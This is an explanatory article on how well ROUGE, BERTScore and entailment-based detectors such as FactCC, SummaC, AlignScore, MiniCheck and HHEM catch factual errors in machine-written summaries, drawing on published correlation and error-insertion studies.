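BERTScore's word vectors mainly help with paraphrase. The metric can match "tackled" with "stopped" and "staff" with "teacher", so the second summary in the worked example would no longer score zero. It is also somewhat sensitive to swapped roles, because "gunman" as the attacker and "gunman" as the person being stopped get somewhat different vectors.

Zhang and colleagues tested metrics on pairs of questions made by swapping words, such as one about flights from New York to Florida and one about flights from Florida to New York. Some pairs still had the same meaning after the swap and others didn't. They measured how often a metric gives a higher score to a pair with the same meaning than to a pair with different meanings, where guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.536 for ROUGE-L, barely better than chance, and 0.685 for BERTScore. On ordinary question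 pairs, the two were almost equal, at 0.740 and 0.761.

Metrics that compare word vectors have more trouble detecting wrong names, dates and numbers. Models like BERT learn their vectors largely by predicting missing words from the surrounding text. "Monday" and "Tuesday" fit into the same sentences, so their vectors are similar, as are those of many pairs of names or numbers. These metrics also average the similarity over all words. If nine words in a ten-word sentence match perfectly and the wrong one has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.98.

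Zhang and colleagues give examples from 560 machine translations, ranked from most to least similar to the reference. One translation gave a lack of English, instead of German, as the reason people were kept out of the job market. Human judges ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. BERTScore also ranked a translation with Tuesday instead of Monday 135th, while the judges ranked it 413th. Another translation gave a man's height as about 1.80 meters instead of 5ft 11in, which is nearly the same, but BERTScore ranked it 551st, far below the judges' ranking of 124th. Zhang and colleagues picked these cases because the rankings disagreed, so the examples illustrate the weakness but don't show how common it is.

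Like ROUGE, BERTScore normally ignores the source and rewards a summary for repeating a reference's unsupported details.

### Tests with inserted errors

To measure how strongly a metric reacts to errors, researchers can insert known errors into a correct summary and compare the scores before and after. Because the rest of the summary stays the same, any change in score comes from the errors. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues did this in *GO FIGURE* (2020) with 500 reference summaries from each of three datasets: XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum, a collection of written conversations with summaries. A program found names, pronouns, verbs and adjectives in the summaries and altered them in five ways.

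| Type of error | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic entity | Replace a name with another from the same source | Ireland's prime minister becomes "Canadian" in a story about his meeting with Canada's |
| Extrinsic entity | Replace a name with one from a different source | He becomes "French" |
| Pronoun | Change the gender | "his first meeting" becomes "her first meeting" |
| Negation | Negate the verb | "has engaged" becomes "has not engaged" |
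| Sentiment | Replace an adjective with its opposite | "powerful" drugs become "weak" drugs |

The first three types count as entity errors and the other two as non-entity errors. The program inserted up to one, two or three errors from one of these groups into each summary. Many summaries had too few words that it could alter, so they ended up with fewer errors than the limit. With a limit of three, the XSum summaries averaged 1.61 entity errors or 1.28 non-entity errors.

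Gabriel and colleagues compared each altered summary with its source, whereas these metrics normally compare a summary with a reference. The ROUGE scores were low because a one-sentence summary can cover only a small part of an article's words. Using the source also gave the metrics an advantage they normally lack, because a mismatch with the source could affect the score.

The table shows the XSum results at the highest level. For comparison, it includes a random summary from the dataset, unrelated to the article, and FEQA, a detector that checks a summary using questions about it.

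| Method | Unaltered | Entity errors | Non-entity errors | Random summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 10.61 | 10.33 | 10.92 | 5.44 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2.56 | 2.49 | 2.52 | 0.39 |
| ROUGE-L | 9.32 | 9.10 | 9.55 | 4.94 |
| BERTScore | 83.76 | 83.21 | 83.26 | 80.08 |
| FEQA | 27.87 | 15.81 | 26.06 | 1.18 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose when the program negated verbs and reversed adjectives, and rose further with each additional error. This is probably because negation adds common words. When "bought" becomes "did not buy", the summary gains "did" and "not", which probably occur somewhere in the article. Both scores also rose very slightly on CNN/DailyMail but fell on SAMSum.

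Gabriel and colleagues count ROUGE-2 and BERTScore among the better metrics because their average scores fell consistently as the number of errors grew, with correlations close to −1. But these correlations don't measure how far the scores fell. We can judge that against the gap in score between an unaltered summary and a random one. On XSum, entity errors at the highest level changed BERTScore by 15% of that gap and ROUGE-2 by only 3%, while FEQA changed by 45%. Non-entity errors didn't have a strong effect on any of the metrics. BERTScore changed the most, by 14%, and FEQA changed by 7%.

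Other tests of this kind show that the metrics can miss even severe damage. According to *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026), shuffling all the words in a summary leaves its ROUGE-1 score unchanged. BERTScore was 60% accurate at telling intact summaries from ones with shuffled, missing or replaced words. He et al. scored altered summaries against real references and found that cutting off part of a summary did not lower its ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L or BERTScore F1.

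ROUGE is better at catching text that is off the subject. When Cachola and colleagues added unrelated sentences to summaries one at a time, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fell with every sentence, though BERTScore did not pass this test. A study by He and colleagues replaced summaries with a short text that only declared itself coherent, consistent and relevant. UniEval, a metric based on a trained language model, scored this text higher than the human-written summaries, while ROUGE-L dropped from 0.286 to 0.126. Factual errors are harder for ROUGE to catch because a summary that confuses the teacher with the gunman is still about the right event.

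Inserted errors show how sensitive a metric is to a particular change, but real errors may look different. Gabriel and colleagues based their error types on a sample of machine-written summaries, in which common types made up 96% of all errors. Even so, a program that swaps words can produce phrases that no competent summarizer would write, such as "Canadian Taoiseach" (Taoiseach is the title of Ireland's prime minister). Summarizers usually make mistakes that sound plausible, which may be harder to detect.

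*CLIFF* (2021), which used altered summaries to train summarizers, found that names were involved in over 55% of the intrinsic errors its annotators had marked. Swapping names within an article therefore imitates a common type of error, but it can't produce extrinsic additions. To create those, *CLIFF* removed a name and had a language model fill the gap. In one example, this changed the place where a sick owl was found from Flintshire, in Wales, to "a field in South Yorkshire". More recent tests use language models to make all of the alterations. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) has a model degrade reference texts to a chosen level while keeping summaries within 10% of their original length. Its prompt for translations also includes a harmless paraphrase as level 0, to show whether a metric reacts to errors or just to new wording.

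Gabriel and colleagues also checked their results on real errors, using 250 XSum and 250 SAMSum summaries written by a fine-tuned version of the language model T5. On XSum, the correlation between BERTScore and the level of error was −0.17, compared with almost −1 for inserted errors. On SAMSum it was 0.03. ROUGE-1 had correlations of 0.07 and 0.01, neither distinguishable from zero. The human labels were uncertain, since one person did most of the annotation and three annotators had agreed only moderately in a trial. The correlations for real and inserted errors are also not directly comparable. The test with inserted errors used averages over 500 summaries that differed only in their errors, whereas the T5 summaries also differed in subject, length and wording, all of which affect the scores.

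## How well metric scores track human judgments of accuracy

Researchers test how well a metric performs on the errors that summarizers actually make by correlating its scores with human ratings of the same summaries.

### System-level and summary-level correlation

The correlation between metric scores and human ratings depends on what researchers average. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) describes the two standard methods. For a system-level correlation, researchers average each system's human ratings and metric scores over all articles, then correlate the averages. This shows how well the metric compares summarizers. For a summary-level correlation, they correlate the ratings and scores of different systems' summaries of each article, then average the coefficients. This shows how well the metric compares summaries of the same article.

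The two can differ widely. In this invented example, three systems summarize two articles, and people rate the summaries from 1 to 5.

| System | Article 1: rating | Article 1: metric | Article 2: rating | Article 2: metric | Average rating | Average metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 35 | 3 | 45 | 4 | 40 |
| B | 2 | 40 | 4 | 34 | 3 | 37 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 1 | 35 | 2 | 32.5 |

Both averages rank the systems in the order A, B, C, so the system-level Kendall coefficient is 1. Within each article, however, the metric and the raters agree on only one of the three pairs (A above C), so the summary-level coefficient is −0.33. This metric would pick the best system but would be worse than chance at picking the better of two summaries.

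Some studies pool all the summaries into one list, regardless of which article they summarize or which system wrote them. Pooling most closely matches the task of finding faulty summaries in a large collection.

### Correlations for individual summaries

Kryściński and colleagues used summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles written by 13 systems, ten abstractive and three extractive. Five online workers rated each summary for relevance, fluency, coherence and consistency (factual agreement with the source), and the researchers averaged the five ratings. They also collected extra reference summaries, since a correct paraphrase is more likely to match one of ten references than a single one.

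The Pearson correlation between ROUGE-1 and consistency was 0.08 with one reference and 0.03 with ten. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L did no better. But ROUGE barely correlated with almost everything these workers rated, including relevance (0.07 for ROUGE-1 with one reference), so the study doesn't show a particular weakness on accuracy.

Kryściński and colleagues suspected that noise in the individual scores was hiding a relationship, so they also compared rankings of the systems. For the consistency ratings, Kendall's coefficient between the ROUGE and worker rankings was 0.27 to 0.30, so the two agreed on the order of nearly two thirds of system pairs. For the three extractive systems alone, it was 0.48 to 0.49 with one reference. Comparing just two rankings of three systems can't produce such a value (without ties, only −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1 are possible), so these figures are presumably averages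 over the articles.

The extractive result is odd, because summaries made of copied sentences contain few factual errors to rate. ROUGE-1 also correlated about equally with these systems' fluency (0.47) and relevance (0.45). The workers may have given each summary similar ratings for every quality, based on their general impression of it.

Maynez and colleagues had better labels, from the trained annotators who marked unsupported passages in XSum summaries. The Spearman correlation with faithfulness was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, 0.162 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and 0.190 for BERTScore, all very weak by their own scale. A classifier that estimated whether the article entailed the summary reached 0.431. Squaring these correlations shows that ROUGE-1 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the faithfulness ranking, and entailment for about 19%. Correlations with truth were lower for every method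 (0.125 for ROUGE-1 and 0.264 for entailment).

Maynez and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among four systems' summaries of each article. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system, yet their ROUGE-1 score was lower (35.9 compared with 38.4).

Even the weak correlation for ROUGE may overstate how well it detects errors. The BERT-based system had both the highest average ROUGE score and the most faithful summaries, so pooling summaries from all the systems would produce some correlation even if ROUGE scores did not separate that system's faithful summaries from its unfaithful ones. Pooling datasets has the same effect. In FRANK, errors were more than twice as common in XSum summaries as in CNN/DailyMail ones, so any score that tends to be higher on CNN/DailyMail will seem to track accuracy.

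Pagnoni and colleagues remove this effect with partial correlations. For each combination of system and dataset, they in effect subtract the group's average metric score from each summary's score. They do the same with the human scores, which are the share of a summary's sentences that annotators judged factual, and then correlate what remains. A metric does well only if it gives higher scores to the more accurate summaries within a group.

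By this measure, ROUGE-1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.14 with accuracy and a Spearman correlation of 0.10. With 2,250 summaries, even correlations this small are statistically distinguishable from zero, but a metric that tracks accuracy this weakly is of little use for finding errors. Its Pearson correlation was similar on the two datasets (0.12 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.15 on XSum). The correlation for BERTScore's precision reached 0.27, but Pagnoni and colleagues had it compare each summary with the article, so that figure is weak evidence of how well it works in normal use, with a reference.

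Pagnoni and colleagues also recalculated the correlations without certain types of error. ROUGE-L was best at detecting content that a reader couldn't verify, such as statements not found in the article. It correlated negatively with errors in who did what, when or where. This fits how ROUGE works, since an invented detail usually adds unmatched words, while a mix-up of two people may not.

### Copying and the SummEval ratings

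ROUGE looks much better in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which reports system-level correlations. Three people who had written about summarization rated the output of 16 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, scoring the same four qualities from 1 to 5. The table shows Kendall's coefficient for consistency, with 11 references per article.

| Measure | Correlation with consistency |
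|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-3 (runs of three words) | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.66 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.19 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.04 |
| Average length of passages copied from the article | 0.65 |
| Share of word pairs not in the article | −0.54 |

The last two rows probably explain the high values. Neither measure uses a reference, yet the length of copied passages predicts consistency better than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 does. Systems that copy long passages make fewer factual errors, and copied news sentences also share long runs of words with the references. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be strong because most of the systems paraphrased little. A metric that gives copied text higher scores can therefore rank systems by accuracy without detecting any errors, but it would not help much in comparing two systems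 that paraphrase equally often.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore F1, the two scores that papers most often report, did only slightly better than chance. Their coefficients mean that they agreed with the experts on about 57% and 52% of system pairs.

Two of the systems have similar ROUGE scores but very different expert ratings for consistency. One copies the first three sentences of the article, and the other, Improve-abs, was trained with a reward for new wording. Both score 39.9 on ROUGE-1, and Improve-abs scores higher on ROUGE-L, 37.3 to 36.1. The experts rated the copied sentences 4.98 out of 5 for consistency and Improve-abs 3.27.

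### Summaries by large language models

Most of the systems in these studies were trained on reference summaries. Large language models can summarize from a prompt without this training, which creates a new problem for reference-based metrics.

Goyal and colleagues compared GPT-3 with BRIO, then a leading fine-tuned system, and T0, a prompted model whose training had included the standard summarization datasets. For 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, three people per article chose the best and worst summaries. These articles had no reference summaries, so the researchers calculated ROUGE on 500 older articles from each dataset.

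| System | Best summary, CNN | Best summary, BBC | ROUGE-L, CNN | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 57% | 24.7 | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 20% | 31.4 | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 30% | 28.5 | 35.8 |

(The percentages are majority choices and can include ties.)

Readers preferred GPT-3 by a wide margin, but ROUGE-L and BERTScore ranked it last on both datasets, partly because the other two systems had learned what the references look like. On a fourth dataset, Newsroom, which T0 was not trained on, GPT-3 scored slightly higher than T0.

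The readers chose the summaries they liked, so their votes don't measure accuracy. The three readers unanimously picked GPT-3 as best for fewer than 30% of the articles. Accuracy did play a part, since readers were told to check the facts, and those who picked BRIO as the worst system for BBC articles often said its summaries contained misleading or incorrect information.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) collected separate ratings for faithfulness. They tested ten language models, some both with and without example summaries in the prompt, and two fine-tuned systems. Raters also judged the datasets' reference summaries. The table shows the faithfulness ratings alongside the system-level Kendall correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings of faithfulness.

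| Quality | Dataset | Rating of the references | Correlation of ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | CNN/DailyMail | 84% faithful | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness | XSum | 37% faithful | −0.27 |
| Relevance | CNN/DailyMail | 3.94 out of 5 | 0.72 |
| Relevance | XSum | 3.00 out of 5 | 0.30 |
| Coherence | CNN/DailyMail | 3.20 out of 5 | 0.48 |
| Coherence | XSum | 4.13 out of 5 | 0.71 |

For each quality, ROUGE-L tracks human judgments better on the dataset with the better references. On XSum, where most references are unfaithful, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful. The best GPT-3 model was also less faithful on XSum when its prompt included five reference summaries (77%) than when it had only an instruction (97%).

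Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues tested whether better references would help by hiring six freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words each. Three writers summarized each article, and for XSum they received the full text, including the opening sentence. Raters found 93% of a sample of these summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the original references. With the new references, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum became much more positive, but the paper shows this only in a graph, without a coefficient.

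This was a small test of one metric on one dataset, but it suggests that bad references were a large part of the problem on XSum. Replacing them is expensive and may not be enough for stronger models, because the best GPT-3 model's summaries were already 98% faithful on average, slightly more than the writers' summaries.

### The case for ROUGE

ROUGE was designed to estimate content coverage, so its defenders can argue that it's unfair to blame it for missing false statements. Some of the evidence supports them. On CNN/DailyMail, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found that ROUGE correlated more with relevance than with faithfulness. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports a Kendall coefficient of 0.73 between ROUGE and human grades for content in REALSumm, a collection of summaries from 25 systems. But in SummEval,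 ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 correlated less with relevance than with factual consistency. The argument also doesn't justify using ROUGE as a paper's only measure of quality.

Researchers mostly use ROUGE to compare systems, not to find individual errors, and averages over thousands of summaries are more reliable than single scores. But Deutsch and colleagues found that even these averages rank similar systems poorly. When they kept only pairs of systems within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points of each other, the average improvement reported on CNN/DailyMail in recent papers, the correlation with human judgments fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on SummEval's relevance ratings and from 0.73 to 0 on REALSumm. Most of ROUGE's apparent success came from pairs with large gaps, which are easy to rank.

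These figures are uncertain because only about a fifth of SummEval's pairs, or around 24, are that close. Correlations over all pairs are imprecise too. The method in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation between ROUGE-2 and SummEval's relevance ratings. Deutsch and colleagues still expect a long run of ROUGE improvements to mean real progress, even if many of the individual improvements do not.

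Even large ROUGE gaps can fail to predict which system readers prefer. GPT-3 scored about 7 ROUGE-L points below BRIO on CNN and 20 below it on XSum, yet readers preferred GPT-3. A large gap seems informative mainly when both systems have learned from the same references. These findings do not support ROUGE as a measure of accuracy, since the ratings in Deutsch and colleagues' study concern content, and the system-level correlation with faithfulness on XSum was negative.

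The most serious objection to the correlation studies is that human ratings are partly random, so a metric can't track them. SummEval had five online workers rate the same summaries as its experts, and the correlation between the two groups' ratings was close to zero. One summary stated that a royal guard's fall "was caught on a manhole cover", when he had actually slipped on one. The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and the workers gave it 3.4. A correct summary that repeated the word "camera" three times got 5.0 from the experts and 3.2 from the workers, who apparently marked it down for its style.

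Even SummEval's expert annotators needed a second round of scoring, in which they reviewed their largest disagreements and could see each other's scores. Their agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.41 to 0.71, though some of them may have just moved toward the others. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), which studies summaries in several languages, reports near-zero agreement when annotators used SummEval's four qualities, so it kept only coherence and consistency.

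Noise is a good reason to distrust the 0.08 that Kryściński and colleagues found, because their ratings also came from online workers. It doesn't explain the later results, since Maynez and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well and the entailment classifier scored more than twice as high as ROUGE on the same labels. Random noise multiplies a correlation by roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variation that isn't noise. If half the variation in those labels were noise, correcting for it would raise ROUGE-1's correlation with faithfulness from 0.197 to 0.28 (0.197 ÷ √0.5), which is still weak.

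Researchers have kept using ROUGE despite these findings. The survey in *References Matter* found it in most recent summarization papers but doesn't show how many of them relied on it for accuracy. Maynez and colleagues recommend pairing entailment with a reference-based metric such as ROUGE, because a system could get a perfect entailment score by copying each article's first sentence, which the article always entails. ROUGE would penalize such a summary if it left out what the reference includes.

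## Detectors that test whether the source supports the summary

Because detectors use the source, they can in principle catch false statements that ROUGE rewards. Most early detectors rely on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so a summary is faithful if its source entails it. Researchers already had models that tested for entailment between single sentences, but making them work on whole articles and their summaries was difficult.

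### Entailment models

An entailment model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns a probability to each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither). Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, give an example in which the premise reports that the Australian Prime Minister, John Howard, has visited Iraq. This premise entails the hypothesis "Howard is a political representative of Australia." It would contradict "Howard has never been to Iraq" and be neutral toward "Howard met Australian soldiers."

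Natural language inference models learn from large collections of sentence pairs that people have labeled, such as MNLI. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the human label. To check a summary, researchers use the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. The score is the probability of entailment, so the other two labels, contradiction and neutral, both count against the summary. An intrinsic error often contradicts the source, while an extrinsic addition is usually neutral.

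Maynez and colleagues applied such a model to whole XSum articles. It labeled 47% of the reference summaries neutral, which fits the many extrinsic additions in them. But it labeled 20% as contradictions, while annotators found intrinsic errors in only 7.4%. Maynez and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on sentence pairs is not ideal for comparing articles with summaries.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) shows that an entailment model can miss an unsupported sentence when it compares a whole summary with a whole source. In one example, the source supports two of the summary's three sentences, but no sentence in the source supports the third. The model still put the probability of entailment at 0.91. In pilot experiments, such models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

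Long articles are difficult for these models, which have learned from short texts. Many can read only about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so the end of a long article may be cut off. The models also tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, and a long article is likely to contain most of a summary's words, even if the summary combines them wrongly.

### FactCC

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tested models trained on existing entailment and fact-checking data and found a balanced accuracy of about 52%, barely better than guessing. They suggest that the training data differed too much from news articles and probably lacked the kinds of errors that summarizers make. Labeling enough real summaries by hand would have cost too much, so they wrote a program that creates errors.

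The program takes a random sentence from a CNN/DailyMail article and labels it correct. It also translates the sentence into another language and back, and labels the resulting paraphrase correct. It then corrupts these sentences in four ways and labels the results incorrect.

| Corruption | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Snow "was predicted" | Snow "wasn't predicted" |
| Pronoun swap | "his estranged wife" | "your estranged wife" |
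| Entity swap | "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" | "Charlton coach Bordeaux" |
| Number swap | a "$12.6million lien" | a "$3.45million lien" |

The replacement names and numbers come from the same article. The program also repeats or deletes random words without changing the label, because real summaries contain such glitches. This produced about a million training examples, half of them labeled incorrect.

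FactCC is a BERT model fine-tuned on these examples. It takes the article and one summary sentence as input and classifies the sentence as consistent or inconsistent. Kryściński and colleagues included the whole article because a summary sentence may combine several parts of it and single sentences often contain pronouns that make no sense on their own.

A second version, FactCCX, also highlights the passage that should support the sentence and the words that seem to be wrong. In one article, publicist Angela Moore said the musician B.B. King was back home with his grandchildren. FactCCX correctly rejected a summary sentence in which Moore was at home with "his grandchildren". Crowd workers who saw the highlights checked summaries 21% faster, and their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

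FactCC's main weakness is that its training errors are not much like real ones. The replacement names in those errors come from the same article, so none are invented, yet out-of-article content was the most common type of error in FRANK's XSum summaries. FactCC's correct training examples are all copies or close paraphrases of a source sentence. According to Cao's survey of summarization methods, FactCC cannot correctly classify highly abstractive summaries.

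Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people notice easily but which are hard to generate with rules. FactCC also misses errors that arise between summary sentences, such as events in the wrong order, because it checks each sentence separately. Huang and colleagues see the reliance on rules as a bottleneck, since rules can hardly simulate every type of error.

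### Dependency-arc entailment

A single score for a sentence doesn't show which part is wrong. Goyal and Durrett therefore check the grammatical links between words, which linguists call dependency arcs. A standard program called a parser finds these links. Suppose the source reports that a teacher stopped a gunman at a school on Monday, and the summary is "The gunman stopped the teacher at the school on Monday". The main links in the summary are:

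- "stopped" and its subject, "gunman": not supported
- "stopped" and its object, "teacher": not supported
- "stopped" and the place, "school": supported
- "stopped" and the time, "Monday": supported

The detector estimates the probability that the source supports each link, then averages these probabilities to score the sentence. If it gave 1 to the supported links and 0 to the two unsupported ones, this sentence would score 0.5, and the zeros would show that the roles are wrong.

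Labeling thousands of links by hand would be hard, so Goyal and Durrett created the labels automatically. They had a paraphrasing model write ten versions of each of 20,000 sentences and rank the versions by probability. They assumed that the lowest-ranked versions contained errors. If a link in one of these versions did not appear in the original sentence, in a known good paraphrase or in the top-ranked version, they labeled it unsupported. In a check of 100 sentence pairs, the labels matched Goyal and Durrett's own judgments 82% of the time.

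Unlike FactCC's corruptions, these errors come from a model that writes text. To see whether that matters, Goyal and Durrett also trained a detector on sentences in which a program had randomly swapped words. It was 98.5% accurate on new swaps but only 29.6% on sentences with some words replaced by synonyms. Every link in the synonym test counted as supported, so the detector wrongly rejected about 70% of them. The detector trained on the paraphrasing model's errors scored 90.2% on swaps and 82.9% on synonyms.

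These tests used automatic labels, and they used paraphrases rather than summaries. Still, they show that a detector can score almost perfectly on the kind of error it was trained on and also reject correct text. A high score on artificial errors is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on real summaries.

Checking links has its own weaknesses. The links don't mark negation or words such as "all" and "some", so the detector has to pick these up from the surrounding text. It also can't penalize a summary for leaving something out. Goyal and Durrett point out that if the source is "In the morning, he goes jogging", the fragment "In the morning" would get a high score.

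### SummaC

SummaC goes back to ordinary entailment models but gives them short texts like the ones they learned from. Its basic version needs no further training:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences, and use an entailment model to score every source sentence against every summary sentence.
2. For each summary sentence, keep only the highest score, which belongs to the source sentence that supports it best.
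3. Average these highest scores.

As a formula:

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ eᵢⱼ

where N is the number of sentences in the summary and eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j. In the example that scored 0.91 as a whole, the best matches for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average is 0.67, and the 0.04 shows which sentence is unsupported.

However, averaging can hide an error in a long summary. If a summary has one true sentence with a best match of 0.95 and one false sentence with a best match of 0.30, it scores (0.95 + 0.30)/2 = 0.625, and a detector that rejects everything below 0.7 catches it. Adding another sentence that scores 0.95 raises the average to about 0.73, so the detector accepts the summary even though it still contains the false sentence.

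| Supported sentences (0.95 each) | Unsupported sentences (0.30) | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.885 | 0.30 |

Laban and colleagues also tried using the lowest score instead, since one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%. This is probably because entailment models make mistakes, and a single score that is too low would cause a faithful summary to be marked unfaithful. Goyal and Durrett had the same problem with grammatical links. They define a sentence as false if any link is unsupported, but scoring by the worst link gave unstable results, so they used the average.

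Laban and colleagues note that summaries usually have three sentences or fewer, so averaging probably did little harm in their tests, but it would do more harm with longer summaries. Users can avoid the problem by checking each sentence's score instead of the average.

The basic version also depends heavily on the single best match, which may be a mistake. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that uses all the scores for a summary sentence. It counts how many source sentences fall into each of 50 score ranges, and a small layer turns those counts into one number. They trained this layer on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. The second version was about two points more accurate than the basic one, but it still averages over the summary's sentences, and its low scores are harder to trace to a cause.

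Splitting the texts only partly explains why SummaC works. Falke and colleagues had already compared sentence pairs in 2019, with poor results. Laban and colleagues attribute those results to the entailment models of the time. When they used one of these models in the basic version of SummaC, balanced accuracy was only 57%.

Training data also affects whether an entailment model has serious trouble with whole articles. Splitting both texts into sentences raised the basic version's balanced accuracy from 56% to 70% when the model was trained only on MNLI. When the model was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, balanced accuracy was 72% with or without splitting.

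### Support spread over several sentences

SummaC relies on a single source sentence to support each summary sentence, but the support is often spread across several. Suppose an article states that Smith joined a company in 2010 and, in a later sentence, that she left after four years. The summary sentence "Smith left the company in 2014" is faithful, but neither source sentence entails it alone, so SummaC would probably give it a low score.

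Laban and colleagues tested the assumption by splitting the source into two-sentence blocks, which improved balanced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The gain may have been small because summarizers of that period mostly paraphrased single sentences or short passages, as Kryściński and colleagues observed. The test also covered only neighboring sentences, so it didn't measure how often a summary combines facts from distant parts of an article.

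AlignScore (Zha and colleagues, 2023) uses larger pieces of the source. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, so an average CNN/DailyMail article makes about three chunks. It scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score and averages these scores over the summary. Facts within one chunk can therefore support a sentence together, but facts in different chunks can't, and averaging can still hide an error.

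AlignScore can handle longer passages partly because it was trained on more than entailment data. Its 4.7 million training examples come from seven kinds of task: entailment, question answering, fact-checking, paraphrase detection, sentence similarity, document search and summarization. Each example has a context, a claim and a label for how well they agree. For question answering, the passage is the context, and a language model turns the question and answer into a statement that serves as the claim.

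More data did not make AlignScore reliable on small details. When Wang and colleagues misspelled the Archduchess Marie Louise's name as "Mari Louze" in a claim, the claim's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. But when they wrote a mountain range's height as "2000 ft" instead of "2,000 ft" in another claim, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02.

Wang and colleagues also found errors in AlignScore's training data. A language model had generated the wrong answers for the question-answering examples, but some of these were the same as the right answer or very close to it. Wang and colleagues cleaned the data and trained a different base model on about a tenth as many examples. The resulting detector was more accurate than AlignScore on average across four benchmarks. Adding examples with altered names and numbers improved it slightly further.

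### MiniCheck

*MiniCheck* (2024) addresses sentences that contain several facts, each of which may depend on more than one part of the source. Its main example is a broadcast transcript in which a host says that airlines will blame factors outside their control, such as weather and labor problems. A guest accepts weather as an excuse but not labor. According to the summary, airlines consider both beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The disagreement is real for labor but not for weather, and a detector can find the error only by splitting up the claim and combining the two speakers' statements.

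Existing training data contained few such cases, so the researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two of OpenAI's language models, create them in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into its individual facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact together but not separately.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. This document supports the claim.
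4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If a check confirms that the remaining information no longer supports the fact, the new document becomes an example that does not support the claim.

The two documents cover nearly the same material, so a detector can't distinguish them by counting shared words. It has to detect that half of the support for one fact is missing. For example, a document could give the year Smith joined the company but not how long she stayed.

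Synthetic documents may not resemble real ones, so a second method starts with human-written documents. GPT-4 summarizes a section in one sentence, and a program removes the section's sentences one at a time. After each removal, the method checks which facts in the summary sentence the remaining text still supports.

The two methods together produced 14,000 examples. The best version of MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), was trained on these and 21,000 existing entailment examples. When the paper appeared, this version was about as accurate as GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. Checking 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

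MiniCheck classifies each sentence separately, so supported sentences can't hide an unsupported one unless a user averages the results. Splitting a sentence into individual facts before checking it did not consistently improve accuracy and took two to four times as much computation.

However, MiniCheck doesn't explain its decisions. The researchers also note that their test data did not require a detector to combine evidence from distant passages or several documents. *MiniCheck* therefore shows that training on combined evidence helps, but not that it solves the problem for long sources.

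### HHEM

The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) is a detector from the software company Vectara, which uses it to publicly rank language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported content. Vectara released the first open version in 2023, and later versions can handle longer texts and several languages. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper with several authors from Vectara, reports that users have downloaded HHEM more than 3.5 million times.

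Vectara has not published the full training recipe for HHEM. Tamber and colleagues disclose only that the open version 2.1 was trained on several datasets, including RAGTruth, in which people marked unsupported words in the output of language models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. HHEM was therefore trained at least partly on real model errors. Without the full recipe, outsiders can't reproduce the model or check whether its training data overlaps with a test set.

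| Detector | Training examples | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 1 million sentences, half corrupted by rule | 110 million |
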